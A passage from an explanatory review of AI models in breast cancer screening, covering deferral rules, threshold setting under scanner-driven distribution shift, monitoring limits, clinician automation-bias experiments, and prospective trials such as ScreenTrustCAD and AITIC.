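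CoDoC's result on data from England is the only one in which combining the model with clinicians beat double reading, and it came from a simulation run by the developers of both the model and the deferral rule.

### Why assigning cases can work where joint decisions fail

Giving people a model's help with decisions has been much less successful in experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied greatly between experiments. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the model (g = 0.46), but tended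 to do worse than the model when the model alone was better (g = −0.54).

In more than 95% of these human-AI systems, a person saw the model's output and made the final decision, so that person had to judge in each case whether to trust the model. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the model was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the model 69%. On bird photographs, the model was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the model 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the model is wrong.

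Researchers fit a deferral rule to confirmed outcomes, so it does not depend on this judgement. The possible rules include "always defer" and "never defer", so the best rule can't do worse than the better of the model and the clinician on the cases used for fitting, as scored by the chosen weighted measure. In the hotel experiment, a rule that never deferred would have scored 73% instead of 69%. A fitted rule can still do worse than the better of the two on new cases, particularly if it was fitted to few cases or the new cases differ from the old ones.

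Separating the decisions also prevents either the model or the clinician from wrongly overruling the other. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the arbitrators overruled the model on most of the extra cancers it had detected.

One possible advantage of joint decisions is that a clinician can look at the image and notice an error that the score does not reveal. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists judged 504 colonoscopy videos of lesions, both with and without advice from an AI model. They followed correct advice more readily than incorrect advice, and they and the model together performed better than either did alone.

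In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argued that it underestimates what people can learn. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the two together did slightly better on average with such feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse without it (g = −0.17), but neither effect was clearly different from zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. Screening is also a poor setting for learning, since a missed cancer may not come to light for years.

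All five tuberculosis models were better than the radiologists overall, yet three improved when radiologists decided selected cases. These results suggest that it is too broad to claim that adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse once AI alone is reliably better. Medical Economics reported that argument, which is based partly on Vaccaro's results, in August 2026.

The contrast with Vaccaro's findings still partly reflects a difference in method. Her meta-analysis excluded simulations, which reuse clinicians' old decisions, so none of the studies in the table above would have qualified. Only 3 of its 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way also gives better results when people make new decisions.

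## Setting a threshold and moving it to another hospital

Every workflow described so far depends on a threshold, which researchers often set using older data from the programme that also supplied the test cases. A hospital that adopts a model has to decide which errors it will accept in return for less reading, then find the threshold that achieves this balance on its own patients and scanners.

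### Counting the cancers that rule-out would lose

Bernstein and colleagues examined this choice for rule-out using the Mirai data introduced earlier, which included 864 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of screening. At each threshold, they counted the cancers among the ruled-out examinations and checked whether radiologists had recalled those women at the time.

They use three versions of the false omission rate. Let R be the number of examinations ruled out, C the cancers among them that radiologists had caught, and M the cancers among them that radiologists had missed. Let K be the number of cancers that radiologists had missed among the retained examinations, which they would still read, and let a be the share of K that they would find under the new workflow. Then:

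- gross false omission rate = (C + M) / R
- net false omission rate = C / R
- adjusted net false omission rate = (C − a × K) / R

The adjusted rate gives credit for cancers that radiologists might newly find among the retained examinations.

At a threshold of 0.20, the system ruled out 85,220 examinations that included 223 cancers, 141 of which radiologists had caught. Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers among the retained examinations. If they now found 30% of these, or about 20, the net loss would fall from 141 cancers to 121. The adjusted rate would then be 0.14% of the ruled-out examinations, compared with a gross rate of 0.26%, which counts all 223 cancers.

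Radiologists might find more cancers because they would have fewer mammograms to read, a larger share of those would show cancer, and they would know the model had retained them. They might also recall more healthy women for the same reasons. The 30% is an illustrative assumption. Bernstein and colleagues had no measurement of the true share, so they tried values from 10% to 70%.

### Choosing between two thresholds

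The threshold of 0.20 maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal, but J gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of specificity. In these data, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers and one point of specificity is about 1,130 healthy women. Maximising J therefore treats ruling out one more cancer as acceptable if radiologists have about 131 fewer normal mammograms to read. Few programmes would accept that trade, since reading those mammograms at one minute each would take a radiologist a little over two hours.

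Their other approach is to choose the threshold at which the adjusted rate is zero, meaning that cancers lost and gained cancel out. With a 30% credit, that threshold is a score of about 0.05, which rules out 36% of examinations. The examinations ruled out include 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the retained examinations, and 30% of those is about 39. The formula therefore gives a small net gain of about 9 cancers, which Bernstein and colleagues round to no net loss.

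Their published counts also show how large the credit must be at each threshold for rule-out to break even:

| Threshold | Examinations ruled out | Cancers ruled out | Of these, caught by radiologists | Cancers radiologists missed among retained examinations | Share of these they must find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
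| 0.09 | 53% | 109 | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

Once the model rules out about 61% of examinations, it misses too many cancers for radiologists to make up the loss, even if they find every cancer they had previously missed in the remaining examinations. Below that level, the result depends on how many of those previously missed cancers radiologists would find, which nobody had measured for this workflow.

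Rule-out also prevents needless recalls. At a threshold of 0.20, the model would have ruled out the examinations of 5,803 healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, or 63% of all the needless recalls in the data. At 0.05, it would have ruled out 2,444, or 27%. A programme might accept missing some cancers in exchange for such a reduction, but Youden's J does not include these recalls.

These numbers are uncertain. With only 30 caught cancers ruled out at 0.05, chance alone could put the expected number anywhere between about 20 and 43. Bernstein and colleagues also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, all from one centre, and followed the women for only one year. They present all their figures as illustrations and suggest that regulators could require the adjusted rate to be zero, after a hospital has run the model on local data and estimated the credit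 in a reader experiment.

### A threshold from 2016 on mammograms from 2023

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tuned on and those it now receives. Kelly and colleagues encountered this when they ran their model at 12 screening sites in two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. In this silent deployment, the model scored live mammograms but nobody used its output in a woman's care. The analysis covered 9,266 women.

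The researchers set each service's first threshold using mammograms from around 2016. After about two weeks, the model was recalling two to three times as many women as the first readers, so the researchers raised the threshold.

| | First reader, first period | Model, first threshold | First reader, second period | Model, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
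| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The target was for the model's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The model just met this target at service 1, but at service 2 its recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's, even though the new threshold was set using that service's own recent cases.

The model could still tell cancers from normal breasts as well as before. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening, its area under the curve for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Women with cancer still scored higher than women without it, but too many healthy women now scored above the cut-off.

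Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer scanners, changes in how readers worked and a different mix of cases. A difference between scanners also appears in their older data, where the model recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women examined on a Hologic Lorad Selenia but 10.9% of the 4,692 examined on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The older scanner supplied most of the data, so a threshold that suited the whole set would mainly have suited that machine. The two groups of women may have differed in other ways, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap.

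### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

The screening service of NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, has tested another commercial model, Mia, twice. The first test used 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019, all from Selenia Dimensions scanners. Mia's developer, Kheiron, had calibrated it on several machines, including the older Lorad Selenia, but had not evaluated it on the Dimensions. At Kheiron's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

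Kheiron then received 16,204 of the examinations to calculate a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. The model's recall rate rose suddenly on four of the scanners, on a different date for each, and the dates matched an upgrade of the scanner software. At the new threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The model had not changed, and the first readers were about as accurate as before.

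The solution was to use a threshold of 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. On the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used for calibration, these local thresholds reduced the recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. The service would have avoided about 16,000 recalls, but Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers instead of 298. That was still more than the first reader, who found 261, but the first reader recalled only 5.4% of women.

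Sharma and Ng (2023) had concluded that Mia had potential as an independent reader across different programmes, countries and types of equipment. Ng, the contact author, worked at Kheiron. The Scottish result is compatible with that conclusion, since Mia's area under the curve was 0.95, but it shows that Mia cannot be relied on to perform well with a preset threshold.

The second test, in 2023, ran a newer version of Mia on live cases. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report that the service paused all changes to its scanners during the study because of the earlier findings. Kheiron recommended recalibrating the model first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the service used thresholds from its old data. Mia recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test.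 De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase was due to either natural variation or another change in scanner software between the two studies.

### How much scanners differ

A national programme would face many such differences at once. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings recorded from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems included seven scanner models, each running between two and seven versions of the control software. X-ray doses on Siemens machines alone ranged from 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard. One screening centre appeared to have image processing made specially for it.

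Scanners sharpen images, reduce noise and adjust contrast to suit the human eye before the model receives them. Developers train models on these processed images because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones for long. An upgrade that a radiologist barely notices can therefore change the pixel values that a model receives.

Training data also tend to be old, because developers ideally confirm that a mammogram was normal by waiting for the woman's next clear screen. By the time they have enough confirmed cases, some of the scanners used will have new software. Mackenzie and colleagues followed one medical physics department for 14 years and found between two and six software versions in use at once on its Hologic scanners alone.

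The audit by Mackenzie and colleagues shows how often the conditions for distribution shift arise. They did not run a model on images from these systems, so it does not show how much accuracy changes. The model can also change. Manufacturers regularly update commercial products, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out, and a threshold chosen for one version may not suit the next.

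### Differences that a new threshold cannot correct

A new threshold helps only if the model still ranks cases well, because changing the threshold does not change the ranking. The area under the curve measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. In the meta-analysis by Ciurescu and colleagues, the 95% prediction interval for the area under the curve in a new setting ran from 0.731 to 0.960. A model at 0.960 ranks about one in 25 such pairs of women in the wrong order, compared with more than one in four at 0.731.

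This interval probably overstates the risk of moving one good product between similar hospitals, because it also reflects differences between products, populations and study methods. But Ciurescu and colleagues could not attribute the spread to the year of publication or to whether a study had added cancer cases to its sample, so a hospital has no simple way to predict where in the range its result will fall. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that a programme cannot rely on the pooled accuracy and must validate a model locally.

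In tuberculosis screening, programmes have had to set the cut-offs of chest X-ray software country by country. Even software that ranks patients equally well everywhere may need different cut-offs, because the disease is much more common in some places than in others. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 65%, and everyone it flags gets a laboratory test. If 15% of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, the programme runs 4,325 tests and finds 1,350 cases, or about 3 tests per case. If only 1% have it, the programme runs 3,555 tests to find 90 cases, or about 40 tests per case. A country with few laboratory tests might accept 3 tests per case but would need a higher cut-off if each case took 40.

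Learned deferral rules are harder to move to another hospital because they depend on the clinicians as well as the model. CoDoC defers at scores where past clinicians did better than the model, so a hospital with more cautious readers, or a different number of readers per case, could have different deferral ranges even if the model's scores were identical. CoDoC's success in its two American tests is encouraging evidence that the method works in more than one place, but the test with another developer's model had only about 30 cancers. The tuberculosis results are weaker evidence of transfer because the rule was fitted and tested on people from the same three centres in Dhaka.

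A shift can also do more damage under a deferral rule than under second-reader replacement. In the earlier example with three score bands, the combination made 280 needless recalls among 10,000 women. Suppose a scanner upgrade moved the scores of 300 healthy women from the middle band, where a clinician decides, to the highest band, where the model recalls everyone. The clinician would have recalled about 30 of them, so needless recalls would rise by about 270, to about 550. Under second-reader replacement, many of these false alarms would go to arbitration, where a person could dismiss them.

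### Recalibrating a model for a new service

The Scottish and London studies suggest a sequence of steps for a service that wants to adopt a model.

Setting a threshold begins with a local sample. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose a threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any English screening centre. None of the women in this sample should appear in the later evaluation, or the results will look too good. The service also has to decide how old the sampled mammograms should be, because older ones have confirmed outcomes but recent ones better represent its current scanners.

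Next, the service sets a target recall rate. Kelly and colleagues wanted to limit the gap between the model and the first reader, and to keep predicted arbitrations below 2.5 times the number with two human readers. A service planning rule-out would instead set targets for the share of examinations ruled out and for the estimated cancers missed as a result.

The third step is a silent run on live cases. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes one in South Birmingham, where Mia ran alongside normal double reading for eight months. A silent run also tests the technical connections. In London, the model's result was typically ready 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human read came after about two days.

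The service then adjusts the threshold if the recall rate misses the target. This requires only recent scores, not outcomes. To make a model recall 6% of women, the service sets the threshold so that 6% of recent scores lie above it. Kelly and colleagues could therefore adjust the threshold after two weeks, long before they could know which women would develop cancer.

This method is fast, but a correct recall rate does not guarantee that the model recalls the right women. If more women in the new sample have cancer, or more are attending for the first time, a higher recall rate may be appropriate, and lowering it could miss cancers. In London, cancer was more common in the second period than in the first, so the two periods were not directly comparable.

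The Scottish experience suggests monitoring the model after it goes live by tracking recall rates separately for each scanner and recording every software change. The scanners received the same upgrade at different times, so an average across all of them would have made the jumps in recall rate harder to see.

### Why weekly monitoring cannot detect missed cancers

A service can detect a problem quickly from its recall rate because recalls are common. If it screens 500 women a week and its model normally recalls 5% of them, that is 25 women a week on average, and the number usually varies by chance between about 15 and 35. If a scanner upgrade doubles the rate, the number rises to about 50, and the service can see the problem within a week.

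Cancers are too rare for a weekly count of missed cancers to show reliably whether the model has deteriorated. At a detection rate of 8 per 1,000, the same service finds about four cancers a week. If the model misses 10% of them, it misses an average of 0.4 a week, and about two weeks in three have no missed cancers. If its miss rate doubles, the average rises to 0.8, but 45% of weeks still have none.

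Kelly and colleagues found only 73 cancers across both London services during the deployment, and recall and detection rates varied considerably from week to week. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, which they say would come from 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the screen-detection rate in their retrospective data, that many cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations instead. The service in the example would need most of a year to do that many examinations, and much longer to check each age or ethnic group separately. Kelly and colleagues suggest pooling data over rolling periods and across services, with central oversight.

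Even this calculation assumes that a person reads every mammogram and so finds the cancers that the model misses. Under rule-out, nobody reads the excluded mammograms once the silent run ends. A missed cancer is then found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screen, up to three years later in England. If the service rules out 300 examinations a week with a false omission rate of 0.05%, it misses about eight cancers a year. If that rate doubled, the service would miss another eight a year, and many of those women would not be diagnosed until long after the change.

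Radiologists could read a random sample of the ruled-out examinations as a check. At a false omission rate of 0.05%, they would have to read about 2,000 to find one cancer and 20,000 to find ten, even if they missed none. That would use up much of the time that rule-out had saved.

De Vries and colleagues suggest imaging realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that imitate breast tissue, after a scanner changes. A service could compare the model's scores for the same phantom before and after an upgrade, which would be quicker than waiting for patients' outcomes. But Mackenzie and colleagues caution that image processing may affect a phantom differently from real breast tissue, so the threshold could no longer be right even if the scores are unchanged.

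## Experiments on how clinicians read the cases passed to them

Simulations of deferral assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would without AI. In practice, clinicians may know that the model passed the case on, may see the model's assessment, and will read a list with fewer normal cases. Each of these could change how they judge the case.

### Telling people that the model deferred

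Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of such messages with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The team included Dvijotham and Cemgil, who also worked on CoDoC. Their model deferred about 1% of images, those with scores in a middle range. The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged whether 80 deferred images contained an animal. The researchers chose images so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions:

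| Share of correct answers | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages. Participants were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate. Showing the prediction without the deferral message lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the model was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 when the model was right. Participants working without help were already right on most of the images the model got right, so correct predictions could improve fewer answers.

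The even split between right and wrong predictions exaggerates this harm, because the model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At that rate, the same gains and losses would reduce accuracy by less than one point instead of nearly two.

A deferral message had a less welcome effect on clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American hospital clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in short case reports. The model gave separate scores for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. They were randomly assigned to see either all the model's predictions or, in place of those likely to mislead, a message that the model had deferred. The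 results below cover only the diagnoses that the model mostly got wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needless treatment, among patients without the condition | Missed treatment, among patients with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld, clinician told | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. After the three cases without AI, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more thought to the conditions with visible scores. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those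 who had. The study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and they also differed in age, sex and profession.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference. The model also withheld only some of its predictions about a patient, whereas a mammography system normally defers the whole examination. Bondi's task is closer to screening in that respect, although its participants were not experts.

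### Following wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

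| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare mammograms with correct and wrong suggestions, so they do not measure how much worse radiologists did than they would have unaided. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily change the decision to recall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice rather than to a working product.

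Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. Moderately experienced readers did so in 46.7%, down from 60.0%, and the rate did not change among the most experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

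False reassurance matters more than false alarms if a clinician is the last person to check for cancer. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three Swedish radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They read the set without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial system's scores and marks. With AI, they recalled 16 women with cancer whom they had missed before, but missed 39 whom they had recalled before. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

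The two radiologists who read each mammogram often withdrew a suspicion after seeing the AI's output. The first reader did so for 66 of 321 women, and 25 of those 66 had cancer. The second did so for 102 of 251 women, and 32 of those 102 had cancer. Most of the changes were correct, but the radiologists could not tell which ones. They withdrew suspicions more readily when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue.

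### When to automate, assist or delegate

Clinicians can also give a model too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on chest X-rays that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the model lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not, because the radiologists underweighted them and treated them as independent of their own judgement.

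The radiologist's reading and the model's output are based on the same image, so treating them as independent is a mistake. If each alone would triple the odds of disease, two independent results would raise the odds ninefold, but two results based on the same shadow might raise them little more than threefold.

Radiologists could underweight the AI's predictions on average and still produce Dratsch's results, because they may ignore many correct predictions and follow some wrong ones. Dratsch had also built trust in the AI by making its first ten suggestions correct. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome their errors in using the AI's predictions, it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to the model, and rarely to a person with the model's help. In a later editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the Agarwal experiment, and the physician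 Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to choose between these options and tested it on online participants who judged whether statements were true. Let x be the model's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and assume that the estimates are calibrated, so that 90% of statements with an estimate of 0.9 are true. Then:

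- accuracy if the model decides = max(x, 1 − x)
- accuracy if a person sees x and decides = V(x), which the researchers measure

The model should decide wherever its chance of being right, max(x, 1 − x), is greater than V(x), the accuracy of people who see its estimate x. If people who see an estimate of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, letting the model decide those statements would raise accuracy on them to 90%. If people who see an estimate of 0.6 are right 70% of the time, they should decide, because the model would be right only 60% of the time. In screening, the calculation would also have to weight a missed cancer more heavily than a needless recall.

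The researchers measured V(x) in a first stage, used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, and tested the predictions in a second stage. The preregistered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants in the second stage, each judging eight claims under each policy. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

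The best policy had the model judge the statements on which it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the model's estimate. Withholding the estimate made no statistically detectable difference. When the model was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the model alone, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They also put in less effort, but this had little effect on the quality of their judgements.

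The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the researchers recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the new policy still gave some statements to people, but its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than that of full automation. Radiologists could likewise add little to the two strongest tuberculosis models in the CoDoC study.

The method assumes that how people respond to a given estimate does not depend on which other cases they receive. This assumption held well enough for fact-checking, but it could fail in screening because removing normal cases changes how often readers expect to find cancer.

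### The prevalence effect

Readers tend to miss a larger share of disease when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Readers who expect almost every case to be normal may search less carefully or demand stronger evidence before they recall someone. Removing normal cases may therefore lead readers to detect more cancers and to recall more people needlessly.

Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable when cancer is rarer. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, where 0.76% of women had cancer, a woman with that shadow would have about a 7% chance of cancer. The threshold that ruled out 75% of examinations also removed 223 of the 864 cancers, leaving 641 cancers among 29,009 women, or 2.2%. Among them, a woman with the same shadow would have an 18% chance of cancer.

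That calculation may overstate the case for recalling her. If the model mainly rules out women without such a shadow, cancer remains about as common among the women who have one. A reader who then recalls more of these women finds more cancers, but with about as many needless recalls for each extra cancer as on the full list.

Low-risk lists could have the opposite effect. In the earlier hypothetical programme, a single reader of the 6,000 low-risk examinations would see one cancer in every 2,000 cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers of such lists to become less sensitive and more specific, which could weaken the protection a single human reader provides.

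Data from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest how much radiologists' reading might shift when cancer is common. Before AI was introduced in their experiment, the three radiologists had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Other radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Nobody told the three radiologists that half the women in the experiment had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised that cancer was common and began to flag more women.

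This is weak evidence for the size of the prevalence effect in practice. Different radiologists did the two sets of readings, and those in the experiment did not have the women's earlier mammograms or medical histories, which might have led them to recall more women. They also read a list in which cancer was more than 20 times as common as in the triaged list from Bernstein's data. But AITIC, a prospective study of triaged screening, recorded a higher recall rate, so an effect in this direction is plausible in real services.

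Even a small change in how clinicians read the cases passed to them could alter the result of a simulation. Yao and Chae discuss a Norwegian study of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. If radiologists read only the examinations that an AI model scored as high risk, their reading volume would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers it had found at screening. A modest rise in detection among the remaining examinations could make up that loss, but the stored readings cannot show whether detection would rise.

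### What laboratory reading can show

Random assignment can show that a message or suggestion changed decisions, but the size of the change may differ in a clinic. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and in Jabbour's, half of the AI-assisted cases included a prediction likely to mislead. Readers may become suspicious when they see so many errors and may stop checking when errors are rare, so laboratory studies could overestimate or underestimate how often clinicians follow a wrong suggestion.

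Readers in a laboratory may also be more willing to flag a doubtful case because no patient's care depends on their decisions. This could explain some of the low specificity in the Swedish experiment. Jabbour's survey took about 20 minutes, which is too short for clinicians to learn where a model tends to fail or to become complacent, as they might after months without an obvious error.

### Loss of skill

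Short experiments cannot show whether clinicians lose skill after relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps, counting only those performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from about 28% to about 22%.

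The study was observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the decline. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods.

The colonoscopy software marked possible polyps during the examination, so doctors may have come to rely on its marks. Under deferral, clinicians would still read difficult cases, and could do so without the model's help, but they would get less practice with ordinary normal ones. Any resulting loss of skill would matter most if a fault or scanner upgrade forced a service to switch the model off, because its clinicians would then have to read every case again.

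## Prospective breast screening studies without randomisation

Prospective studies run a model as women attend screening. Unlike in a simulation, the model's flags can lead to further tests and a diagnosis. Some studies apply two workflows to the same women, while others compare groups of women within a running service.

### ScreenTrustCAD: a model as the third reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a paired study at a Stockholm hospital. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and a model from the South Korean company Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the model's score and markings during this discussion, but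 not during the first reading.

Since every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found:

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled after discussion | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the model | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The model alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

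One radiologist and the model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls. The study set a wide non-inferiority margin of 15% fewer cancers because earlier research had found a gap of that size between the most and least sensitive quarters of radiologists. The width of the margin had little effect on the conclusion, since the combination also narrowly passed a test of superiority.

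The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030 women. After discussion, 160 of them were recalled, and 8 had cancer. The model alone flagged another 1,898, of whom 87 were recalled and 19 had cancer. Replacing the second radiologist with the model would therefore have missed 8 cancers and found 19 others, with 73 fewer recalls. In all 19 cases, the model had marked the place where the biopsy found cancer.

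The radiologists dismissed 95% of the women flagged only by the model, compared with 84% of those flagged only by the second radiologist. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious encouraged the radiologists to dismiss the model's flags. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the model could help find. Women dismissed in this way had no further tests, so some may have had cancer, as did many of the women dismissed in Warren and colleagues' arbitration experiment. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to look for such cases.

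For every 100,000 women screened, replacing one radiologist would save 100,000 reads but add 1,562 discussions. Even if a discussion took each of the two radiologists as long as five reads, the extra discussions would offset only about 16% of the saving.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the model alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. But the study did not test a service without human first readers, in which no doctor would look at about 94% of the mammograms. The radiologists who decided on recalls knew what the first readers had concluded, and without that information they might have been worse at judging which of the model's flags needed a recall.

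All the results come from one hospital with one make of scanner, and Lunit helped fund the study. The researchers had used older mammograms to set the model's threshold so that it would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists, but the gain they observed was about twice that. They concluded that a service might need to recalibrate the model repeatedly.

### AITIC: no human reading of low-risk examinations

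*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports on AITIC, a paired trial of rule-out in 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024. The trial compared a partly automated workflow with standard double reading without AI, and every woman's examination went through both.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes an AI workflow that classified examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists, with the model's help, read the examinations that scored 8 to 10.

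| | Double reading | AI workflow | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reads | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | As above |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% | Almost none |

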